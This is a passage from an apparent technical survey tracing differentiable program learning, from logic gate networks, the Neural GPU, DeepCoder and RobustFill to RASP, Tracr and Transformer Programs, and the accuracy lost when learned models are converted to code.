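A large part of such a network may also contribute little. In an ordinary network with 12 layers of 256,000 gates, 49.81% of the gates had not settled on one function by the end of training, especially in the early layers. The soft-hard gap grew as the networks got deeper. When Gumbel noise was used to choose one gate at a time, every gate settled, the gap stayed small at every depth, and training reached the same accuracy 4.5 times faster.

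Yousefi and colleagues explain part of this effect mathematically. Averaged over the noise, the loss is approximately

original loss + π²/(12τ²) × curvature

where τ is the temperature and the curvature is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the gate's scores, each divided by τ. Training with noise therefore favours wide, flat valleys over narrow ones. Rounding the weights at the end changes the loss less in a flat valley. The noise in Neelakantan and colleagues' experiments served to get training out of bad states, while this noise also influences which good state it settles in.

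Giving gates a choice of wires can also help. Petersen's gates are wired at random, and the wiring never changes. *LILogic Net* (2025) lets each gate learn which wires to use. In a one-layer network of 2,000 gates, accuracy on a classification test was 87.1% with fixed wiring, 94.3% with eight candidate wires per input and 97.0% with 128. With four layers, accuracy rose from 95.4% to about 97.8% with 16 candidates, then fell to 96.9% with 128, which also took four times as long to train as the fixed wiring.

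But spare ways to describe the same gate are harmful. A gate with two inputs is fully determined by its outputs for the four possible input pairs, so four numbers are enough to specify it, yet the usual method trains sixteen weights. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a position puts a weight of 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on "A or B":

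| A, B | Blended output | Copy A, the gate selected | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The blend behaves most like "A or B", but hard selection picks "copy A" because that gate has the largest weight. The paper identifies this overlap as the leading cause of vanishing gradients in these networks, and it replaces the sixteen weights with a description without redundancy.

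Slopes give reliable information only about nearby changes, as Gerlach found when using them to decide how to discretise a logic gate network. They predicted well whether it was safe to fix a gate at the function it already favoured, but were unreliable for finding better functions further from the current blend.

### Recovering a circuit from examples

*Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) tested whether a method can recover an exact circuit, which good image classification doesn't show. The test used random circuits with five layers and 32 input and output bits. Half the gates copied a bit, and the rest were either AND and OR gates or gates that output the majority of three bits. The learner received input-output pairs but no information about the wiring.

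Their own method doesn't minimise a loss. Every unit outputs exactly −1 or 1, and the method has to satisfy two sets of conditions. Under the first, A, each unit's output must follow from its own weights and inputs by a clear margin. Under the second, B, the units must fit together, so that each output equals the input it feeds and the weights are the same for every example. If z stands for all the values in the network, one step is

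new z = z + β(z_A − z_B)

where z_A and z_B are the closest points to z that satisfy each set, and β is the step size. The method has found a solution when the two points coincide. The distance between them can increase along the way, which allows the method to leave places where the conditions nearly fit but cannot be reconciled. Gradient descent has no comparable way out of the trap in the parity chain.

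With 256 or more examples, accuracy on new inputs rose towards 100% for both kinds of circuit. The 256 examples are not far above the minimum, which Elser and Lal estimated at 176 for the AND and OR circuit and 132 for the majority circuit. An ordinary network trained by gradient descent showed no sign of reaching 100%, even with 512 examples and a million steps.

The comparison was less closely matched than TerpreT's. Both networks had the same number of layers as the true circuit, but the margin in the constraint method also forces each unit to behave like a simple gate with at most three relevant inputs. The ordinary network's units had no such restriction. Elser and Lal present the ordinary network's results as baselines, and they did not test trainable logic gates.

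Restricting the options further can make their method succeed more often, whereas Gaunt and colleagues had improved gradient descent by adding options. In one task, a network had to assign a different five-bit code to each of 32 random strings and reproduce the string from its code. All 20 attempts succeeded when each unit could have at most five relevant inputs, but none did when the limit was seven, even though every solution allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one.

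Gradient descent did recover an exact rule in one case, when the task was to learn one step of Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next value depends on the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. Elser and Lal added a penalty that pushed most of the ordinary network's weights towards zero. With 96 or 128 examples, the network first fitted the training data. Its weights then kept shrinking for a long time before it quite abruptly became correct on every test input. The same penalty didn't help with the random circuits. When the task was to predict two steps of Rule 30 at once, the network struggled to fit even its training data.

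## Why most research moved to unconstrained networks

After about 2018, most of the field moved from soft machines and differentiable interpreters to general networks with no program structure built in. One explanation is that soft programs could not be trained. Training was certainly unreliable, and discrete search did better than gradient descent on Gaunt and colleagues' benchmark.

But low success rates don't fully explain the move to unconstrained networks, since people could often train many times and keep a run that worked. Researchers at the time also complained that soft machines were slow and learned each new problem from scratch, even after solving many others.

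### The Neural GPU

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) argued that Neural Turing Machines are hard to train because soft reading takes a lot of computation and the programs they learn are sequential. The steps of a sequential program can't run in parallel, and gradients have to pass back through a long chain of them. Their alternative, the Neural GPU, is halfway between a soft machine and an ordinary network. Like a program, it runs for more steps on longer inputs, but it has no heads, registers or named operations.

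The network places the whole input in a grid at the start. For two 20-digit binary numbers with a multiplication sign between them, the grid is 41 cells long and 4 wide, and each cell holds 24 numbers. All the cells then update at the same time, each using its own contents and those of its neighbours:

new s = u s + (1 − u) c

Here s is one of the numbers in the cell, c is a proposed replacement, and u is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to keep. The network computes u and c with the same weights in every cell. Each step consists of two such updates, and the number of steps equals the length of the input. After the last step, the answer is in the first column of the grid. Kaiser and Sutskever compare the design to a cellular automaton.

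This design also provides enough computation for multiplication. According to *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016), the number of operations in recurrent networks and Neural Turing Machines grows in proportion to the input length n. The Neural GPU updates a grid of length n for n steps, so its number of operations grows with n². Long multiplication as taught in schools needs about this many, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other.

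Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 digits. They compared it with a recurrent network that had an external stack, and with an LSTM that had attention, a mechanism for looking back at any part of the input. The share of answers with every digit correct was:

| Task | Digits in each number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
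| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 200 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100% | not tested | 0% |

Each figure is the best of 729 training runs. Many of the Neural GPUs worked for numbers of 40 or even 200 digits, but usually only a few worked for 2,000 digits. Training was therefore still unreliable without the named operations.

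The Neural GPU also needed a relaxation, because a loop has to repeat the same instructions on every pass and this was hard to learn directly. Kaiser and Sutskever therefore started with six sets of weights, used in rotation, so that different steps could do different things. A growing penalty then pulled the sets together until one average set could replace them. Without this method, even the training examples for multiplication were hard to fit, but almost all of the 729 runs that used it fitted them.

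### Long carries and leading zeros

A network could score perfectly on random numbers without having learned arithmetic. Adding 1 to 0111 in binary gives 1000, because the carry passes through three columns. Price and colleagues pointed out that in random binary numbers the chance of a carry passing through k columns is 2⁻ᵏ. For 20 columns that is about one in a million, so random tests hardly ever include such a case. When they tested long carries deliberately, the trained networks typically failed beyond about 20 columns. In decimal the chance is 10⁻ᵏ, and most networks became unreliable after six columns, where the chance is again about one in a million.

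Adding difficult examples to the training data helped only a little. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 columns, the longest possible with the 20-digit training numbers, but still failed at 30.

Price and colleagues also trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between seven and nine columns. About 5% managed at least 33 columns, and the best managed 112. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 columns would take 200 million attempts.

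Networks trained to multiply failed in stranger ways. One that was nearly perfect on random 100-digit numbers correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits with leading zeros. Networks from different starting points failed on different pairs, so averaging several of them removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

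A written addition program has an instruction such as "add the carry to the next column", and anyone reading it can see that it applies no matter how many carries came before. People can only test a Neural GPU, and they have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, whereas a computer could check every case for the recursive networks of Cai and colleagues.

Training became more reliable. Kaiser and Sutskever could not get their network to learn decimal multiplication, but Price and colleagues succeeded by using larger networks and training them first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, then replaced the smooth functions that keep the network's values within a range with linear functions cut off at the limits. They also penalised units that stayed at a limit, and allowed data to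 move sideways through the grid.

Freivalds and Liepins' version learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps instead of 30,000. All five networks they trained got at least 99% of the digits right on 200-digit numbers, but most still made a few mistakes on short numbers, sometimes on training examples. They wrote that a network has truly inferred an algorithm only if it makes no errors at any length, and that theirs had not achieved this.

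### The advice to use more data

Gaunt and colleagues ended the TerpreT paper by recommending that researchers turn program synthesis into pattern matching on large amounts of data, and give the learner other information as well, such as a description in English. They did not expect machine learning to help by providing better ways to search for a program that fits a few examples.

Five of the paper's seven authors soon worked on systems of this kind. Alexander Gaunt, Marc Brockschmidt and Daniel Tarlow co-wrote *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016), and Rishabh Singh and Pushmeet Kohli co-wrote *RobustFill*. In explaining the change of direction, *DeepCoder* accepted that differentiable interpreters were worse than discrete search, and added that they solve each problem independently, so they learn nothing from one problem that could help with another.

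But Gaunt, Brockschmidt and Tarlow had not given up on differentiable interpreters. In the same month, they and John Feser also published the study of functional languages. They acknowledged that differentiable interpreters had solved only very simple problems, but gave three reasons to continue. The interpreters could be combined with other neural networks. Training on small batches of data might suit large or noisy datasets better than discrete search. And the approach was new and had been studied far less than the alternatives. The conference talk *Reading and Reasoning with Neural Program Interpreters* likewise proposed differentiable interpreters for Forth and the logic language Prolog as a way to teach machines to reason about what they read.

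### DeepCoder: guiding a discrete search

DeepCoder leaves the search to conventional software and uses a neural network to tell it where to look first. Its programs are short sequences of list operations, with 34 functions to choose from. Balog and colleagues give this example:

```
input:   -17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11
output:  -12, -20, -32, -36, -68

keep the negative numbers
multiply each by 4
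sort
reverse
```

The output alone contains several clues, since its numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order. A network can learn to recognise such patterns from enough examples, which are easy to produce. Balog and colleagues generated large numbers of programs automatically, ran them on suitable inputs and recorded the results. The network receives five input-output examples from one program and estimates, for each of the 34 functions, the probability that the program uses it.

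One of the search methods first tries programs that use only the most probable functions. If none fits the examples, it adds the next most probable function and searches again. Suppose the search time is proportional to Cᵀ for C functions and programs of T lines. With five lines, 34 functions give about 45 million combinations and ten functions give 100,000, so a good guess about which ten to use makes the search about 450 times faster.

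On programs of three lines, the network made several search methods faster. The times below are the limits per task that each method needed to solve a given share of the tasks:

| Search method | Share of tasks solved | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 60% | 0.31 s | 0.11 s |
| Adding functions in order of probability | 60% | 0.86 s | 0.027 s |
| λ², a synthesis tool for list programs | 60% | 84 s | 13.5 s |
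| Sketch | 20% | over 1,000 s | 2.1 s |

The network was now speeding up Sketch, the solver that had done best in the TerpreT benchmark, ahead of gradient descent. A wrong prediction usually only slows the search, because the search eventually includes the missing function. The result is an ordinary program that fits the examples exactly, so it doesn't need to be discretised.

Balog and colleagues also trained a recurrent network to write the whole program, one symbol at a time. This network was much harder to train and was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two lines, although they thought a better design might succeed. DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions, because its language had no way to write a new loop. The five examples it was given were also probably more informative than a person would typically provide.

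### RobustFill: writing the program as text

Four months later, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, did train a network to write whole programs. Their task came from FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after the user has typed a few entries. For instance, if the user turns "January" into "jan" and "February" into "feb", the program should take the first three characters and make them lowercase.

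It is hard to get from examples to a program but easy to go in the other direction. Devlin and colleagues generated random programs, ran them on random text and trained the network to recover each program from its results. The network saw 256 million programs in about a day of training. It wrote each program as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 430, and training minimised

−Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | examples, earlier tokens)

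The network is differentiable, but it writes the program as ordinary text that an ordinary interpreter runs, so training never runs a blend of programs.

The test had 205 real spreadsheet tasks. For each task the network received four examples, and it got credit only if its program was correct on six others. The system kept up to 1,000 of the most likely programs, ran them on the four examples, and chose the most likely one that reproduced them all. The best version solved 92% of the tasks, compared with 34% for the previous best neural system. FlashFill also solved 92%, but its developers had used these tasks while building it.

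Devlin and colleagues then compared program synthesis with program induction, using nearly identical networks and the same training data. The induction network wrote the new output without producing a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, while the synthesis network solved 81% when it could try 100 candidates. With only one candidate, the synthesis network did about as well as the induction network. So most of its advantage came from running its programs and rejecting those that failed. An induction network's answer for a new input can't be checked this way, because the correct output is unknown.

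The two networks also failed differently. A program tends to be right on every row or wrong on most of them, and fewer than 10% of tasks had a mixture of right and wrong answers, compared with 33% for the induction network. Someone filling a whole column might therefore prefer a program. A network that is often right might be more useful for suggesting values in single cells, although the synthesis network was still about ten percentage points ahead when Devlin and colleagues counted individual answers.

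Each mistyped character in the examples lowered the networks' accuracy by only about two percentage points, while one or two made FlashFill nearly useless because its method depends on exact matches. However, purely neural methods don't guarantee a correct program, as *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) notes.

These results weaken the complaint that built-in operations restricted the earlier systems, because DeepCoder and RobustFill also used small, hand-designed languages with a fixed set of operations. They gave up training by running a soft version of the program, and in return one network could handle many tasks without being retrained. RobustFill took about 0.3 seconds per task with 100 candidates, whereas a TerpreT model had to be trained again, often many times, for every new program.

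However, neither paper tested a differentiable interpreter on its own tasks, so the evidence that general networks with more data did better comes mostly from comparisons with other neural networks and conventional search.

### Attention and soft memory

Much of RobustFill's accuracy came from attention. Using the same kind of search with 100 candidates, a basic network without attention solved 51% of the tasks, and the best version with attention solved 83%. Attention is also the central component of transformers, and it resembles the way a Neural Turing Machine reads its memory, so one could argue that soft memory succeeded in the form of attention.

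Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for machine translation in September 2014, a month before the Neural Turing Machine appeared. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed size, which worked poorly for long sentences. With attention, the network computed a new weighted average over all the words of the original sentence each time it wrote a word of the translation.

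Only part of the Neural Turing Machine works like attention, which reads by comparing contents. The translation network doesn't need to erase or overwrite the sentence it is reading, or move a head from one row to the next. A transformer also computes new vectors for each position instead of learning where in a shared memory to write them. Its success is therefore good evidence for soft reading by content, but it doesn't establish that soft writing or learned head movements work well.

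The comparison also helps to separate Kaiser and Sutskever's two complaints about the Neural Turing Machine, that its reads took a lot of computation and that its steps had to run in sequence. A standard transformer still reads from every available position, but during training it can process all the positions in a text at once, so the sequential steps may have been the greater obstacle. Adding attention wasn't always enough. The LSTM with attention failed completely at binary multiplication, and the Neural GPU's results didn't improve when Price and colleagues briefly tried adding attention to it.

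### Language models that write code

Language models extend RobustFill's method from a small language to general-purpose ones such as Python. They learn from large collections of human-written code and other text, so nobody has to design a special language or generate all the training programs. Users can also describe a task in English, as Gaunt and colleagues and Balog and colleagues had hoped. A coding system can then run the program, read any error messages and try again, which is a more flexible form of RobustFill's checks.

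Łukasz Kaiser made a similar move, from the Neural GPU to transformers. The speaker biography *Lukasz Kaiser* credits him with co-inventing the transformer and working on GPT-4 and Codex, OpenAI's code-writing models. According to the episode summary of Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, he uses Codex daily and has become ten times more productive in his own research, but is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. Neither page gives his reasons for the move.

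Researchers still work on differentiable interpreters and on learning logical rules by gradient descent. The Neural Language Interpreter of Macfarlane and colleagues largely overcomes the objection in *DeepCoder*, because what it learns from its training tasks helps it find programs for new ones. On a later version of the DeepCoder tasks, it did substantially better than a transformer trained on correct programs, but the comparison did not include today's large language models. Macfarlane and colleagues say that a main obstacle to harder tasks is the computation needed to search for each new program.

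The documented reasons researchers abandoned soft programs are that the machines were slow and hard to train, that discrete search found programs more reliably, and that each problem had to be solved separately. It is therefore only partly right to say that researchers abandoned them because they could not be trained. Freivalds and Liepins showed that the slowness and difficulty of training were partly due to engineering. The need to solve each problem separately came from how people used gradient descent, and doesn't imply that gradient descent can never find a discrete program.

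The later forum post *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* argues more broadly that designers keep making networks more complicated until a simpler, more general one replaces them, as more computation takes over work that people had done by hand. This general pattern fits the move from soft machines to transformers, but the post is an outside interpretation, not an account by the people who made the change.

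Built-in program structure can also complicate a network without making it easier to understand, if the trained network doesn't use it. In a Cambridge dissertation, Rampersad tried to train a network to discover its own hierarchy of subprograms with only weak supervision. The network learned, but it behaved essentially like an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network and didn't use the hierarchy. Rampersad attributed this to local minima.

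When training succeeds in TerpreT, the program text contains everything the system has learned. A language model can also write a program that people can read, test and sometimes prove correct, and that runs without the model. But the program doesn't show why the model wrote it or what the model would write if the request changed slightly. Both depend on billions of weights that nobody can read as code. If the model answers a question directly, there may be no program to read.

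## Transformers trained to become code

Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer before training so that software could convert whatever it learned into Python. The restricted transformer has to make discrete choices, so training it requires a relaxation, and it had several of the same problems as the soft machines of 2014 to 2018. Other researchers convert ordinary transformers after training. NeuroExplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports that this often works for models that generalise to longer inputs.

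### RASP and Tracr

A transformer represents each input symbol, or token, as a vector and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for each position, compares it with a key from every position, and averages the values at the positions whose keys match best. A small feed-forward network then changes the vector at each position separately.

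RASP is a programming language with an operation for each of these parts. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed it to describe what transformers can compute, much as finite-state machines do for recurrent networks. The "select" operation records which pairs of positions satisfy a condition, "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions, and elementwise operations change each position by itself. Once the length of a sequence is known, reversing it takes two lines:

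```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", the indices are 0, 1, 2 and the second argument is 2, 1, 0, so the first position selects "y", the second "e" and the third "h".

The RASP compiler works out how many layers and heads a program needs. Reversal needs two layers with one head each, because the first layer has to find the length of the input. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes, and others with fewer layers. On reversal, two-layer transformers averaged 99.9% accuracy and one-layer transformers averaged 23.1%. But training doesn't always find the solution a person would write. Transformers with one layer fewer than predicted sorted almost as well, apparently because they counted how often each symbol occurred.

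In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable a separate part of the vector and implements operations on categories as lookup tables. They also used gradient descent to compress the vectors in a compiled sorting model. The smaller model was still almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer computed the same intermediate results as the original program. It seemed to store each token's destination as a single number instead of a one-hot vector.

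### How a Transformer Program works

Tracr converts a program into weights, while the weights of a Transformer Program can be converted into a program. The vector at each position is a list of named variables, each one-hot over k possible values. The list starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head adds its output as a new variable and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

A head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. Each choice is a gate, a one-hot vector over the available variables. The head also has a predicate matrix, a k × k table with a single 1 in each row, which gives the matching key for every possible query. Each position copies the value from the closest match, or from the first token if nothing matches. Allowing only one matching key per query keeps the code short but makes "less than" hard to express, because one query would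 have to match several keys.

In one task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier. For b3c4a3c, the answer is 4. A Transformer Program with two layers of one head each was correct on every test sequence. Its first head copies the previous token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
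| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| First head's output | start marker | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The second head uses the token as its query and the first head's output as its key. The token at position 7 is c, and the first head outputs c only at position 4. The second head therefore copies the token at position 4, which is also 4.

After training, software writes each predicate matrix as a list of conditions. Part of the first head's code amounts to:

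```
if position is 2:       match position 1
if position is 3:       match position 2
if position is 1 or 9:  match position 0
```

The last line is wrong for position 9, which comes after position 8. The error is harmless because the longest sequences end at position 9 and no later position uses the result. A reader can find the mistake and work out that it doesn't matter, which would be very hard to do from the weights of an ordinary transformer.

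The larger programs also have numerical heads, which count the matching positions instead of copying from one of them, and feed-forward layers, which read two variables and look up the result in a learned table. At the end, a classifier adds up the scores from all the variables for each possible answer. Its weights remain ordinary real numbers after conversion.

Training adjusts a score for every option in every gate and predicate row. Together these scores, Φ, define a probability distribution over discrete programs θ, and the loss is an average over that distribution:

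loss = average over θ drawn from p(θ | Φ) of −log P(correct answer | input, θ)

Friedman and colleagues drew the samples with Gumbel-Softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. They then took the most probable option for every choice.

### Resemblances to earlier systems

Most of these choices have close counterparts in the systems of 2014 to 2018:

| Choice in a Transformer Program | Earlier counterpart |
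|---|---|
| Which variables a head reads | Which registers feed a module in a Neural Random-Access Machine, or which arguments fill a slot in TerpreT |
| Which position a head copies from | Content lookup in a Neural Turing Machine |
| What a feed-forward layer computes | Choice of operation in Neural Programmer, or the trainable rule table of TerpreT's toy automaton |

Giving each result its own variable also resembles the immutable registers of Feser and colleagues.

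Friedman and colleagues say they built directly on RASP, the Gumbel-Softmax method of Jang and colleagues, and Tracr, from which they took the separate variables and the rule that each position copies from exactly one other. They also name the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, its recursive version and inductive logic programming as precedents. Their references don't include the Neural Turing Machine, Neural Programmer, TerpreT or the differentiable Forth machine, so the similarities in the table aren't evidence of influence. Anyone who uses gradient descent to learn which inputs, operations and addresses to choose is likely to arrive at a similar design.

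### Layers instead of loops

A Transformer Program has no program counter and no loops whose length depends on the input. It runs the same layers in the same order every time and processes all positions in parallel. This avoids the blurring that undecided jumps caused in TerpreT.

But a calculation that needs more steps needs more layers. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) wrote an addition program by hand for this architecture. It uses n + 2 layers to add n-digit numbers, because a carry may have to pass through every column. The Forth sketches of Bošnjak and colleagues could add 32-digit numbers with the same few lines they used for one digit. A smaller Transformer Program for addition may exist, since Lee and colleagues didn't try to prove that theirs was the smallest.

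Transformers can be made to run any program in principle. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled a language of condition-and-action rules into a modified transformer and showed that the language can express any computation. They designed the network by hand, so their result doesn't show whether training would find such programs.

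The other large change is that learned tables replace built-in arithmetic, such as Neural Programmer's "sum" operation. In a Transformer Program, subtracting a position from the length requires a table with an entry for each pair of values. The table has no entries for positions beyond the maximum length, and a reader has to recognise that it represents subtraction. Tables can also be very large. Lee and colleagues' hand-written program for ranking values by frequency needs one with roughly N^V entries, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of different values. With a length of 8 and six values, that is about 262,000 entries.

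### Perfect programs that training misses

Friedman and colleagues tested their method on the seven tasks from the RASP paper, using inputs of at most 16 tokens for checking brackets and 8 for everything else. On five tasks, the best program got more than 99% of tokens right. The exceptions were a double histogram, which counts how many different values occur equally often (98.4%), and ranking values by frequency (75.7%). The programs also scored higher than a standard transformer at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles (76.1 compared with 70.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall).

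The Transformer Programs performed much worse on larger problems. With 16 tokens and 16 possible symbols, they were more than 50 percentage points behind standard transformers in the hardest case. The learned code was also much longer than necessary. The best program for reversal had 1,893 lines, and automatically removing code that had no effect reduced it to 713.

Some of the code consisted of rules of thumb. In one sorting program, an attention head looked for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling the next four. If it found the number, the program was more likely to output that number in those places.

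For many tasks, it is possible to write a Transformer Program by hand that makes no errors, so Friedman and colleagues concluded that the main problem was training. They examined this with reversal. In the hand-written solution, the first head finds the position of the end marker, the feed-forward layer subtracts the current position from it, and the second head copies the token from the resulting position. They set some of these choices to the correct values before training and left the rest random:

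| Choices set correctly at the start | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| All those listed below | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| All except what the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| All except the first head's predicate | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| All except what the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| All except the second head's predicate | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
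| All except what the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The feed-forward layer's subtraction table started out random in every run, and training usually learned it once the heads were right. The heads were harder to learn, because the right predicate is useful only if the head reads the right variables, and the first head's result is useful only if the second head uses it correctly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to get stuck in local minima when learning attention, as gradient descent did on the parity chain.

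Starting with most of the solution could be worse than starting with none of it, as the last row shows. This may be because nearly certain choices have tiny gradients, so the rest of the model couldn't easily switch to another method. Bunel and colleagues found the same problem of tiny gradients with compiled programs.

### Accuracy lost in conversion

Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks, using 48 model sizes and five random starting points for each task. They counted an answer as correct only if every token in it was right, which they call sequence accuracy. The table gives the best models from this search, followed by the results they selected after changing the training data or the model:

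| Task | Correct tokens | Correct sequences | Correct sequences after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | no improvement |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | no improvement |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% |
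| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% |

The improved score for frequency ranking comes from a soft model and a test set with more ties, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier score.

Even a good soft model could lose most of its accuracy when converted to code. After 71 passes through the training data, one addition model reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50%, but the Python program extracted from the same weights got only 14.16% of answers right. The scoring differed slightly, but the program was graded only on the digits of the answer, which should if anything be easier.

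Training was still in its early stages at that point. If the run followed the usual schedule, the temperature was about 1.3, and an option scoring 2 points above its only alternative would get about 82% of the weight. A head could therefore still blend several variables, and later parts of the model could come to depend on the blend, much as a mixture of x+y and x−y can return x.

Continuing to lower the temperature gave a much better program, but after 500 passes it scored 56.12%, below the soft model's accuracy. Choosing the weights with the best soft accuracy would have given a far worse program than waiting until the end. Similarly, on the double histogram, all five models exceeded 99.89% in soft form during training, but their final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

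There is more than one way to measure the loss. Yousefi and colleagues take the absolute difference between soft and discrete accuracy, which doesn't show whether discretisation helped or hurt. Gerlach keeps the sign and separates three gaps that together give the distance from the final discrete model to the best possible one:

training gap = error of trained soft model − error of best soft model

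relaxation gap = error of best soft model − error of best discrete model

discretisation gap = error of discretised model − error of trained soft model

Gerlach defines these gaps for logic gate networks, but they also apply here. If a perfect discrete program exists for the addition task, the best soft model is also perfect and the relaxation gap is zero. The addition model then has a training gap of 9.50 percentage points and a discretisation gap of 76.34, ignoring the small difference in scoring. A model can have no discretisation gap and still be poor if it was equally wrong before and after conversion.

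In Gerlach's experiments, the entropy of a gate's weights, which measures how spread out they are, had little relation to how the loss changed when that gate was fixed.

### An error that sampled tests missed

Lee and colleagues' histogram programs had to give, for each number in a list, how many times that number occurred. One of them answered every test sequence correctly, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered 6 at every position.

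The code showed why. The relevant head selected every 4 and counted them correctly, giving 7. But the program takes its possible answers from the column names in its classifier table, which run only from 1 to 6. No training example had required a 7, so the program had no way to output one. Only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs need that answer, so it is not surprising that random tests missed them.

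A second histogram model of the same size, trained from a different starting point, failed on 42 inputs. Six of these needed a 7, but the other 36 needed a 6, which was already an available answer, so the missing label was only part of the problem. Lee and colleagues added many examples with large counts and retrained the whole model from five starting points. All five discretised networks were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

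The corrected program still doesn't work as a person would expect. In one of the five, the count of 7 makes 6 a more likely answer than 7. A later operation adds the counts at all seven positions to get 49, which gives 7 the higher total, 67.8 to 54.4. Each step is readable, but it would be hard to tell from the steps that the program is always right. Running it on every input shows whether it is right for lists of up to seven numbers.

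For some tasks, Lee and colleagues used the constraint solver Z3 to search for inputs on which a known program failed. Gaunt and colleagues had used the same solver to find programs. For the double histogram, the search took about 100 minutes for lists of six numbers and hadn't finished after eight hours for lists of seven. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven and found no errors.

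### What better training data could fix

Changing the mix of short and long numbers in the training data, using more examples and allowing each variable more values raised sequence accuracy on addition from 2.73% to 58.48%. The relaxation therefore didn't cause all of the original failure. A further version, which also had more attention heads, reached 76.30% but still made mistakes with carrying, such as 19 + 22 = 31.

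Changes to the training method were less successful. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) proposed a revised method to narrow the performance gap between readable and ordinary transformers. When Lee and colleagues implemented it for frequency ranking, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

The fix that worked for histograms failed on sorting. The original sorting program had a perfect test score but turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Training on more lists with repeated numbers fixed the errors on lists of six identical numbers, but the average number of failures rose from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 possible inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of data, one model sorted every list correctly, though the four others trained on the same mixture did not.

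For frequency ranking, the code explained individual errors but not the whole method. The program has to list each value once, starting with the most common. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but the original program answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second answer through the classifier:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count of the 4s | 15.894 | 15.797 |
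| The count of the 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The program had correctly counted four 4s, but the classifier's weights made that count lower the score for 3 much more than the score for 4. The version trained on more ties answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count favoured the wrong answer. Each program has 96 attention and feed-forward components and more than 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues did not work out either program's complete ranking procedure.

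## Extracting programs after training

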